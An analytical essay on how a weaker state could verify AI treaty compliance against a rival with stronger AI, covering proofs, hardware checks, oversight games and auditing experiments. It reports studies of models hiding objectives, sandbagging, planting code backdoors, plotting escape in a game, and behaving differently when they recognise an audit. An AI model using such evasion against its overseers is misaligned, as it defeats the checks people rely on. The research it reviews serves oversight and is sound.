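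Mismatched hardware adds to the problem. In another experiment that Veit cites, researchers ran tens of thousands of automatically generated model variants on chips from several makers. Results from AMD's chip disagreed with Nvidia's 0.2% of the time, and results from Huawei's chip disagreed with Nvidia's 5.1% of the time. If the 5.1% rate held for real workloads, an American inspector that reran 300 honest Huawei jobs on Nvidia chips would see about 15 false alarms. The inspector could use Huawei chips instead, but would then have to trust the other side's hardware. For finished models, the fixed random seeds in *DiFR* deal with much of the variation.

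### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A trusted data centre still has to handle A's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in the same 1985 paper, would convince B that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In a classic example, A wants to prove to B that it can colour a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match, without revealing the colouring. A colours the map and covers every country, then B uncovers any two neighbours and checks that their colours differ. Before each new round, A swaps the colours at random and covers the map again, so B can't combine what it sees into the full colouring. If the map has 100 borders and no valid colouring exists, at least one pair of neighbours must match in every round. B has at least a 1% chance of picking such a pair each time, so A's chance of avoiding detection for 1,000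 rounds is less than 1 in 20,000. Cryptographers can translate a claim such as "this program, run on this secret data, gave this result" into a puzzle of this kind.

For AI, the difficulty is the amount of computation the prover needs. In 2024, zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters, a run that normally takes about a second. Another system, Kaizen, took 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with only 10 million parameters, though a checker could verify the proof in 130 milliseconds. Even if engineers have since cut zkLLM's roughly thousandfold overhead by a factor of a hundred, the prover would still need about ten times the computing power of the original work to prove all of it. Proving a random sample would take much less.

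Most compact proofs of this kind also offer a weaker guarantee than IP = PSPACE, because they are secure only against a prover that can't break the underlying cryptography. The same is true of the hash that fixes the log. If A's AI secretly found a way to break the cryptography, it could forge evidence that B's AI would accept. This seems unlikely for well-studied hash functions, but the risk grows with the capability gap.

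### Should states verify inference before training?

Since proofs of whole training runs are not feasible, some proposals would first check the simpler claim that a data centre is only running finished models (inference). Amodo, an engineering firm, lists this claim alongside the more demanding claim that training follows agreed code and data. It asks companies and governments which they need most.

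Inference is easier to check than training. The model stays fixed, the prompts and answers are small, and an inspector can recompute any answer without repeating those before it. In training, every step changes the model and depends on the steps before it, so the inspector needs saved copies of the weights, which are huge and keep changing.

States could also make training impractical even if they don't understand what the chips are computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests grouping chips into sets of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each set and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection can carry text but not the updates that chips must exchange to train one large model. This method requires physical access to the chips but doesn't require inspecting the code.

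*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* adds memory wipes every few minutes, which would erase a newly trained model before the operator could upload all of it for use. Another measure, recomputing outputs, is aimed at reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from large quantities of its own output. Much of that work looks like ordinary inference, so the operator could hide the results in normal traffic and collect them elsewhere. Recomputation would keep the capacity for such hidden messages below 0.01%. The author guesses that any one of these measures would probably block training with current algorithms, and that getting around them would take at least a year.

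That guess assumes no rapid AI-driven research, an assumption most likely to fail in the state with the stronger AI. A year might still be long enough to build something better. The value of inference-only checks also depends on the agreement's purpose. They fit a freeze on training but not a treaty that permits some kinds of training, and they don't stop A from using its best existing models to design weapons or better algorithms. To prevent that, B would have to check which model A is running and what A asks it to do.

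For a freeze, starting with inference seems right to the extent that a slow cable and a wiped memory work the same way whichever side has the better AI. But the engineering is at an early stage. Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the verification equipment and publishes its results, including the failures.

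### Proofs too long for anyone to read

Mathematics now offers the clearest examples of a weak checker certifying work by a much stronger AI. In a proof assistant, a small core program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from fixed logical rules. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it.

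Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, which makes line-by-line human review impractical. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) explains that people need only confirm that the short formal statement matches Fermat's claim, because the kernel, the program that checks the proof, verifies every step.

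The same method works for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are 180 million lines long (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). They show that the programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes, but they don't rule out other bugs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and assume a particular model of the processor and operating system.

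*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) moves from proofs about crashes to proofs about secrecy. Its AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof that the machine code behind the messaging app Signal has certain security properties. The proof relies on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which define those properties and the processor's behaviour. A competent team can review those 26,000 lines without being as capable as the AI that wrote the rest.

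An inspector must also check that the proof proves the right claim. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) runs its audit in a separate process so that the AI can't tamper with the checker. It also compares the submitted file with the original to confirm that the AI changed nothing except the proof and imports from trusted libraries. The audit doesn't rely on any of the tools the AI used.

B could use this kind of proof for the software in monitoring devices, or for the program that compares reruns with the log. Cost is less of an obstacle than it was. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates that AI-written proofs cost a few dollars per line of code. However, *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that even an AI model with a few billion parameters is far too large for the tools to handle, so A could not simply prove that its model is harmless.

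These results suggest that a treaty between unequal parties could require A to prove its compliance in a form that B's simple checker accepts, instead of asking B to find the flaw in A's conduct. A's stronger AI then helps B, because it makes the proofs easier to produce. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define refusal to cooperate as itself a violation. But failure to prove compliance is weaker evidence of a violation than refusal, because an honest state might also fail to find a proof. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of programs for which Claude could not find one. Treaty drafters would have to choose claims that honest states can reliably prove, and allow another form of inspection when a proof fails.

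### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof of the wrong statement is useless to B. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs with proofs for a set of simple coding problems. The checker accepted 99.1% of them, but only 1.9% of the accepted proofs referred to a separately defined specification, and 94.7% stated nothing about what the program's result should be. The method they reproduced did not require such statements, so this was not a failure of the model, but anyone who read only the acceptance rate would have badly overestimated what the proofs established.

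Some errors are harder to see. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI that had to formalise a false piece of arithmetic beginning "3ˣ = 5". The AI declared x to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies the equation. Anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false conclusion became provable. The paper also cites a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications. If A's AI drafts the statement and B's AI reviews it, the capability gap matters again at this step. B's best protection is to write the statement itself and keep it short.

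That will be difficult for many treaty rules. Veit lists four calculations that all fit a chip maker's claim to support an 8-bit number format. A cap on "training runs" is even vaguer. If A trains a model, stops, and continues from the same weights a month later, it is unclear whether A has made one run or two. A much better lawyer or programmer will find more of these gaps, and A could exploit them even if every proof it submits is valid.

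B must also link the proof to physical chips. A could carry out a lawful computation on a few chips, prove it correct, and present it as the work of an entire data centre. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, writes that checking a system another party operates brings all the technical difficulties of checking a system under one's own control, and more. To make the link, B needs evidence from outside A's software, such as devices on the network cables, power meters, and seals on the equipment. A stronger AI may look for weaknesses in these devices rather than in the mathematics of the proof.

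None of these methods covers work that A never declares. B could rerun every logged job and find no errors while 5,000 chips ran in a warehouse missing from the log. B would have to search for that warehouse, and an easy way to check answers is of little use until B has a candidate site to check.

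## How well do weaker AIs catch stronger ones in experiments?

When A offers no proof that a simple program can check, B's AI has to judge evidence that a stronger AI may have arranged. Researchers have tested how well models do this, mainly because developers expect to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Methods for this kind of supervision are called scalable oversight.

### Four games between unequal players

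In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had more than a dozen language models play each other in four games where an overseer tries to stop an evader. The models took both roles.

- **Mafia** is a party game with six players, one of whom is secretly the killer. The killer removes a player each night, and by day the players discuss and vote on whom to expel. The five villagers are the overseers.
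- **Debate** has two models argue for opposite answers to a question. The overseer is a judge that reads the transcript and picks a side.
- **Backdoor Code** asks the evader to add a hidden fault to a short program that still passes its tests. The overseer reads the program and decides whether it contains a fault.
- **Wargames** is a story about an AI that plots its escape from a fictional company over five months while a monitor tries to contain it. A third model narrates and decides whether the AI got out.

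From the results, Engels and colleagues worked out two Elo scores for each model in each game, one as overseer and one as evader. They chose the scores that best reproduced the observed win rates under the standard chess formula:

overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((evader's score − overseer's score) / 400))

If the overseer is 200 points behind, the exponent is 0.5 and 10^0.5 is about 3.16, so the overseer's chance is 1/4.16, or 24%. If it is 400 points behind, its chance is 1/11, or 9%.

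They then compared skill at each game with general ability, which they measured using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. This is a rough measure, since people may vote for the more pleasing answer rather than the more capable model.

Engels and colleagues expected a model's skill at the game to depend on its general ability in three stages. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above that level, skill rises roughly in a straight line until the model plays as well as the game allows, after which further ability adds nothing.

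They checked this on a simple game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by bringing the count to 1, then 6, 11 and 16. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their scores were flat at first, then rose, then levelled off once the programs used the best strategy.

The oversight games gave these results:

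| Game | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Evader's skill as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises, more steeply than the evader's | Rises |
| Debate | Rises | Flat |
| Backdoor Code | Rises | Rises, more steeply than the overseer's |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat |

In three of the four games, general ability helped the overseer more than the evader. The exception was the game closest to inspecting a data centre's software, but even there, the strongest evaders did not clearly win more than half their games against the weakest overseers. More capable evaders won more often because they produced working faults more often. Their working faults were no more likely to escape notice. A state with months to prepare could keep trying until it had a working fault, so the stronger AI's advantage in producing one might matter less in practice.

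Wargames' finding that more capable models did not escape more often deserves less trust, because the game measures storytelling as much as escape. The narrator introduced the same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, in 12% of the stories, usually as the person the AI tries to manipulate. The models also tended to use similar strategies, which may explain the finding. Debate's result held on three sets of questions, but on a fourth, more capable judges did hardly any better than weaker ones.

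### What a gap costs the overseer

While both players are on the rising part of their curves, a short calculation separates the effect of a gap from the effect of shared progress. Let g be the overseer's general ability, measured from some reference level, and let the evader's be g + gap. Each side's skill is a starting value plus its slope times its general ability:

overseer's skill = overseer's start + overseer slope × g

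evader's skill = evader's start + evader slope × (g + gap)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the overseer's lead:

lead = task bias + (overseer slope − evader slope) × g − evader slope × gap

Task bias is the difference between the two starting values, which is how far the overseer would lead if both sides were at the reference level. The term with g shows which side gains when both improve and the gap stays the same. The term with the gap shows how much the overseer loses because the evader is ahead.

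Suppose the task has no bias, the overseer's slope is 0.8, the evader's is 0.5, and the evader is 400 points ahead in general ability. When the overseer is at the reference level, it is 200 points behind at the task and wins 24% of the time. If both sides then gain 400 points of general ability, the overseer recovers 0.3 × 400 = 120 points and wins 39% of the time. With the slopes swapped, its win rate would start at 14% and fall to 7%. Whether the overseer does better or worse as both sides improve, with the same gap in general ability, therefore depends on which side has the steeper slope at the task.

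B's loss also depends on which side's model changed. If A pulls ahead while B's model stays the same, B loses the evader slope times the gap. If B has to use a weaker model against the same opponent, it loses the overseer slope times the gap. In the Debate results, the evader slope is about zero, so a judge does about as well against stronger debaters as against weaker ones. But a weaker judge still makes more mistakes, so B can't rely on the near-zero evader slope to make up for a poor model of its own.

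Once both sides have reached the top of their curves, their skill no longer depends on general ability, so the size of the gap stops mattering. In the counting game, a model that knows the strategy and moves first will beat any opponent, however intelligent. An inspector that had to move second would therefore lose to any opponent that knew the strategy. Checking a formal proof is an inspection task on which a simple program has already reached the top, but searching a country for a hidden building is probably nowhere near it. If B can get no better at a task but A can, each improvement in A's AI reduces B's lead.

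### Checking in stages

Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight would succeed if the evader were 400 points ahead in general ability. The estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. They fall further as the evader gets stronger.

These figures are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one. If the check succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and checks the next. Adding stages makes the capability gap at each stage smaller, but every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of stages for each game.

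Checking in stages helps only if the task favours the overseer. Suppose both slopes are 1 and the evader is 400 points more capable. If the overseer would lead by 400 points against an equally capable evader, a direct check succeeds half the time. With one intermediate model, the overseer leads by 200 points at each of two stages and wins each 76% of the time, so both checks succeed 58% of the time. If the task favours neither side, a direct check succeeds 9% of the time and two stages succeed only 6% of the time.

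Engels and colleagues included a direct check among the options they compared, so on their fitted curves it can't do better than the figures above. If B simply asked its own model to inspect the code of a rival 400 points ahead, it could expect a success rate of at most 10%, the figure for Backdoor Code. The 51.7% for Debate should be compared with chance, because a judge that tosses a coin is right half the time. If the 51.7% came from a single debate, it would be hardly better than guessing. If it came from two stages, the judges would have to be right about 72% of the time in each.

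All four figures are extrapolations, because the models in the experiment ranged from about 1,100 to 1,380 points on the Arena scale and no two were 400 points apart. The estimates assume that the straight lines continue and that success at one stage doesn't affect the next. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, which is far behind the models of late 2026. The figures can't easily be applied to the 460-point difference that CAISI measured between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, because CAISI's scale is based on test problems rather than the votes Arena uses.

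Nested oversight would also be hard to arrange under a treaty. B would need models of intermediate strength to check and then use as its own inspectors, and A has little reason to supply them. If B accepted a model from A and failed to detect that it was secretly loyal to A, B would be relying on an inspector that worked for A.

### Weak judges and strong debaters

Debate is a way for a weak inspector to make use of a strong AI's ability. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, hoping that it would be easier for one debater to expose a lie than for the other to defend it. A judge could then recognise the truth even if it couldn't find it alone.

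The first tests with language models had mixed results. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped the judge when the debaters had read a passage that the judge had not. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to tasks such as mathematics and coding, and found weak effects or none when the judge could see all the material. So some of the earlier benefit probably came from debaters quoting evidence, rather than from the judge reasoning better about evidence it already had.

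Experiments with newer models have given clearer results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose an answer and argue for it. A second copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They tested the judge with and without the critic on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract visual puzzles. The judge's score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

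| Strong model and judge | Task | Strong model solves | Judge solves | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
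| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |

The two small changes could be due to chance. The first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions, but was still clear.

The size of the capability gap does not explain where the critic helped. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet it gained as much as judges that were much closer in ability to their debaters. Elasky and colleagues hypothesise that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Neither condition held where debate failed, but five pairs are too few to establish the hypothesis.

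When the critic did help, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers. It could point to something specific, such as an input on which a program failed, and the judge could confirm it. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit. A strong critic could help B similarly by pointing to one line of a log that doesn't match a power meter's reading, which even a modest model could check.

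A critic helps only if it tries to find the fault. If A supplies both models, they can agree to hide it, and Engels and colleagues likewise warn that advanced debaters might collaborate to deceive the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a method in which two models work through their differences step by step until they agree. With this method, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with a debate, while two groups of stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A weak judge may find an agreed account easier to check than a clever argument, but the objection about collusion is stronger here, because B has little reason to trust an agreement between two models that A supplied.

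Other work suggests that a judge needs some minimum ability for debate to be useful. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), seven judges assessed the same four debaters. Six ranked them identically, and the weakest could not tell them apart, which fits the flat start of the curve that Engels and colleagues proposed. The paper concludes that weak judges could meaningfully assess even superintelligent debaters. That conclusion is too strong, because a judge can correctly decide which model argues better without noticing that the winner is lying.

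Human judges may benefit more from debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. The effect on weaker language models ranged from significant improvement to a decline, and in most settings they showed no comparable gain. B might therefore do better if human inspectors, rather than its own weak AI, read the arguments of two strong AIs, although people can read far fewer arguments.

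### Searching a model for something hidden

A treaty inspector may have to examine a model that A has prepared for the inspection. Auditing exercises imitate this by having one team plant a property in a model and another team look for it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had four teams examine a model trained to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Three teams found the objective. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data.

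Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI investigator. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single investigator succeeded 13% of the time, and a system that ran many investigators and pooled their findings succeeded 42% of the time. If the runs were independent and the system always recognised a correct answer, about four runs would be enough to reach 42%. Running many probably helped less than that because investigators tended to fixate on early ideas, and several could make the same mistake. Anthropic found that tools for searching the training data and reading the model's internal workings were crucial to success. It had also used this task to develop the investigator, which might therefore succeed less often on an unfamiliar case.

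*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours and was further trained not to admit to it. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, which is close to what an inspector might worry about in a rival's model. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could question a version at length and then make ten guesses, and any correct guess counted as a success.

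With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Against the hardest type of model to audit, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Access to the models' internal workings helped much less than in Anthropic's earlier exercise. It raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type of model, but lowered it slightly on the models trained most robustly against confessing. Some tools produced so much irrelevant material that the investigator followed false leads. Others produced the right clue, but the investigator didn't understand it. In one case, a tool picked up signs of programming contests in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the investigator then asked general questions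 about puzzles. *AuditBench* also did not provide the training data, which was one of the crucial sources in the earlier exercise. A right to search A's training records might therefore be more useful to B than a right to look inside the finished model, provided B can tell whether A has edited the records.

Claude Haiku 4.5, the inspector in these failures, is newer than Llama 3.3 70B and probably more capable, so an inspector can miss hidden behaviour even when it is the stronger model. The results don't give a false alarm rate, because all 56 models had hidden behaviour.

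*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute exercise in which auditors examined five models. Two performed below their ability on some tests unless they received a secret cue. The other three were honest, though some had harmless oddities that looked suspicious. The auditors were a team of three or four people with AI tools and a weaker model they knew to be honest.

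The auditors first spent up to 160 person-hours on the models without being allowed to train them. They classified only one of the five correctly, fewer than they could expect from random guessing. They suspected all three honest models, and the only model they confidently recommended for use was one of the two sandbaggers. That model's answers closely resembled those of a genuinely weaker model, so reading more transcripts could not have helped much.

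In a second phase of up to 80 person-hours, the auditors could train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed and cleared one honest model, but they dropped their correct suspicion of the other sandbagger, so they were right about two models out of five. Training on a single worked example restored the full performance of the sandbagger they caught. The auditors ran out of time to try this on the task where the other was underperforming, but a test after the game showed that it would have worked there too.

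The same training raised one honest model's score on a science test by 10 percentage points, so an improvement does not prove that the earlier score was deliberately low. A treaty could spare inspectors from having to judge this by defining a model's capability as what it can do after a short period of training. Inspectors would still need permission to alter a copy of A's model. They would also need worked examples of the dangerous task, which B may not be able to write if A's model is far ahead.

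Taylor and colleagues note that ten models (including five from an easier trial) and a single team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates. The rules may also have made the false alarms look worse. To win, the auditors had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagger, so they may have overstated their suspicions. One of the auditors' tools, which measured signs of deception inside the models, correctly pointed to the sandbagger they missed, but they did not trust it enough to act on it. An inspectorate that has to justify an accusation to a rival government would need much more confidence in such a tool.

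Auditing works much better when the model doesn't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had one person and an automated auditing agent examine five models, three of which were trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it. The auditors identified all three and did not flag the two harmless ones. A treaty inspector could hope for a similar result against a careless violator, but a state with a strong AI and a reason to cheat would probably try to hide its violations.

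### Models that recognise an inspection

An audit is informative only if the model behaves the same way during it as at other times. Taylor and colleagues point to evidence that frontier models can recognise tests and act differently in them, which is known as evaluation awareness. Good behaviour in a test therefore gives an inspector weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, studied how easily real conversations can be told apart from those of an automated auditor that looks for cheating on coding tasks. On average, its audits were judged more realistic than real conversations only 4.6% of the time. When the auditor received the instructions, tools and code used in real work, the figure rose to 32.8%, but the models' rate of cheating did not change significantly.

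B would find it harder to make its tests realistic, because A owns the materials that make an audit convincing. Even a perfectly realistic test would fail if A told its model that inspectors were present, or ran a different model that day. B could avoid part of the problem by sampling records of the model's ordinary use, produced before anyone knew which ones B would examine. B would then have to protect the secrets of A's users and trust that the records were complete.

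### From single models to states

None of these experiments closely resembles a treaty. They last hours or weeks and pit one model or small team against another, while states have institutions, physical evidence and years to search. Several of these differences favour the inspector. Unlike a villager in Mafia, for example, an inspector can read meters and may get tips from insiders.

Repeated inspections also give B more chances to catch a violation. An inspector that catches a violation 24% of the time would catch it at least once in five independent inspections 75% of the time. But inspections with the same AI are not independent if A's disguise exploits a consistent weakness in that AI, as Anthropic's results with pooled investigators suggest. False alarms accumulate too, and at 5% per inspection, an honest state would have a 23% chance of at least one false accusation in five inspections.

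Other differences make the inspector's job easier in the experiments than it would be between rival states. In the four games, Engels and colleagues instructed the evaders to deceive but did not train them for it. The auditors knew that someone had planted something, and they had the right model to examine. B may not know whether there is a violation, and A will choose what B sees. If B uses a public model, A may also have practiced against it beforehand.

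The success rates from these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often B would catch A. The method of estimating slopes is easier to transfer. Before relying on AI to inspect data-centre logs, for example, treaty designers could have models of different strengths forge and check simulated logs, then fit the same curves. That would show how much a capability gap lowers the detection rate on that task, and whether the next generation of models is likely to lower it further. They would still have to repeat the tests with each new generation, because a linear trend fitted to today's models may not hold for slightly stronger ones.

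## When technology improves on both sides, does hiding or finding gain more?

In the games between unequal models, shared progress favoured the side whose skill rose faster with general ability. Nobody has measured how fast each side's skill rises when one state hides a weapons programme from another. The closest substitute is a debate among nuclear strategists over whether better computers make missiles and submarines easier to hide or easier to find. That debate is mostly about war, so its conclusions need checking against cases where the searchers were inspectors.

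### Why hiding might gain

Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argue that planners have wrongly expected information technology to help mainly the searcher. A state hiding its forces knows the truth about them, so it can record them in detail, model how they look to a satellite or radio receiver, and test disguises against the model. The searcher has to build its model from data that is noisy, incomplete and perhaps planted.

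Machine learning makes disguises easier to make. In a generative adversarial network, one program produces fakes while another tries to tell them from real examples, and each learns from the other's results. The technique became known for photographs of people who don't exist, but it could also produce the radar or radio signature of a missile launcher. Software that detects fakes needs genuine examples for comparison, and the hider can corrupt those examples by adding signs of forgery to its real radio traffic. Geist and Blumenthal concede that deception has rarely dominated wars, which they attribute to haphazard planning and commanders' reluctance to put effort into a trick that might fail.

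*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) introduces a report by the research organisation RAND on four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. Geist is one of the report's seven authors, so the report develops his argument rather than confirming it independently. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, the report describes how AI planners might direct swarms of decoys, move equipment when no satellite is overhead, send false radio messages and sometimes reveal real forces to add to the confusion.

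If A hides one launcher among 19 decoys that B can't distinguish from it, a single check finds the launcher 5% of the time. B can be certain of finding it only by checking all 20, so which side has the advantage depends largely on whether a convincing decoy costs A less than a check costs B. The RAND report predicts that AI will make uncrewed machines cheap enough to field in large numbers, which would presumably make mobile decoys cheaper too.

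Geist's other argument comes from computer science. Lin (2025) explains it in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. A searcher has to work out which arrangement of forces would produce the reports it has. More reports rule out some arrangements, but they also add to the computation. If two sensors each report 20 vehicles, there are about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways to pair the reports, but an efficient method lets a computer find the best pairing quickly. With three sensors, the general problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

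This is a weaker obstacle than it sounds. Lin points out that the result concerns the worst cases, that typical ones may be manageable, and that an approximate answer often takes far less computation. An approximation can fail badly if its assumptions are wrong, and a clever hider would try to make them wrong. The searcher therefore has no guarantee of success, but this doesn't show that the hider will usually win.

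American officials seem to share Geist's pessimism. *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reports that they think information is already less transparent than it used to be and forecast that AI will reduce transparency further.

### Why finding might gain

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press took the opposite view in 2017, in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. They write about counterforce, which means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them. States have protected these weapons by putting them in hardened silos or moving and hiding them. Lieber and Press argue that accurate missiles can increasingly destroy weapons in silos and that better sensors are making hidden weapons easier to find, although mobile missiles remain hard to locate.

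Press updated the argument in 2023 in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*. Drones, undersea robots and unattended ground sensors now supplement satellites and aircraft. Some sensors identify vapours that leak from a building, and some satellites can reveal underground facilities. Many sensors watch a site continuously, which makes it harder to move equipment between satellite passes. AI can sort through far more of this material than human analysts can. Press adds that even sceptics expected quantum sensors to reach reasonably mature use in roughly a decade.

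Press accepts that early AI was easy to fool but expects more training data to make it better at detecting faint patterns. A 2022 RAND report offers some support. It found that tricks that make objects invisible to image-recognition software are hard to use outside the laboratory, partly because the attacker must know so much about the system, and that combining different sensors makes these tricks even less effective. But it also noted that simpler methods of hiding are often cheaper and more effective, so it does little to refute Geist on decoys. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) draws on the fighting in Ukraine, where military and commercial sensors direct large numbers of precision weapons and have made deception harder.

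A more general argument for finding is that a liar has to make a false account agree with every independent record, including records that don't exist yet, while a true account agrees with them without anyone's effort. Suppose a covert project leaves traces in 20 independent records, such as freight manifests, power readings and satellite images, and A's AI disguises each well enough to fool B 95% of the time. All 20 disguises succeed only 36% of the time. If a better AI raises the success rate for each record to 99%, all 20 succeed 82% of the time, but with 100 records, all of them succeed only 37% of the time. Finding therefore gains if the number of independent records grows faster than the liar's error rate for each record falls, though nobody has shown that it will.

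North Korea ran into this problem in 1992. It told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, that it had separated plutonium from reactor fuel only once, in 1990. Some of the plutonium in any sample decays into americium at a known rate, so the ratio of the two shows when the plutonium was separated. The inspectors' samples pointed to several separations in different years. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused.

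If A is lying, it can much more easily keep the records it writes itself consistent, because its AI can generate them all from one simulation. Cross-checking also produces false alarms. There are 190 ways to pair 20 records, and if each pair has an independent 1% chance of conflicting through honest error, B has an 85% chance of finding at least one conflict even if A is innocent.

Forecasts on both sides can go wrong by assuming that only one side improves. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the methods of finding them as evolving together. Lin gives the example of radar, which exposed bombers until their operators learned to jam it, scatter reflective strips and fly low.

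### A model of the race

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, put both sides into a single model. They give one score to technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret, such as 3D printing and expert advice from AI, and another to technologies that help others detect it, such as satellites and AI that analyses trade data. Their Relative Advantage Index (RAI) is the difference:

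RAI = hiding score − detection score

Hiding starts at 20 and detection at 50, so the index starts at −30. The scores have no units. Allison and Herzog chose them to reflect a general view that detection is currently ahead. The index then sets the chance that others discover a secret programme:

detection probability = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The 0.10 is the minimum detection probability, because some programmes will be discovered however well they are hidden. The probability is 55% when the scores are level, 89% when detection leads by five points, and 21% when hiding leads by five. Small changes therefore matter a great deal when the scores are close and very little when they are far apart.

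The hiding score rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. The detection score rises only in steps, because governments have tended to upgrade detection after a crisis. The standard upgrades add 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. A much larger set of upgrades adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six, which takes the detection score to 82, and also makes detection more sensitive to any lead. States begin secret programmes, on average, once every 20 years. In a variant of the model, they try up to four times as often once hiding is far ahead.

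The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years:

| Initial doubling time of hiding technology | Standard upgrades | Large upgrades | Standard upgrades, more attempts when hiding leads | Large upgrades, more attempts when hiding leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

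In the fastest case, hiding overtakes detection after about 13 months with standard upgrades and 17 months with large ones. Four months' delay is hardly worth the cost, so Allison and Herzog favour export controls, limits on access to model weights and efforts to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb. They also find that when hiding technology improves quickly, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling its size does.

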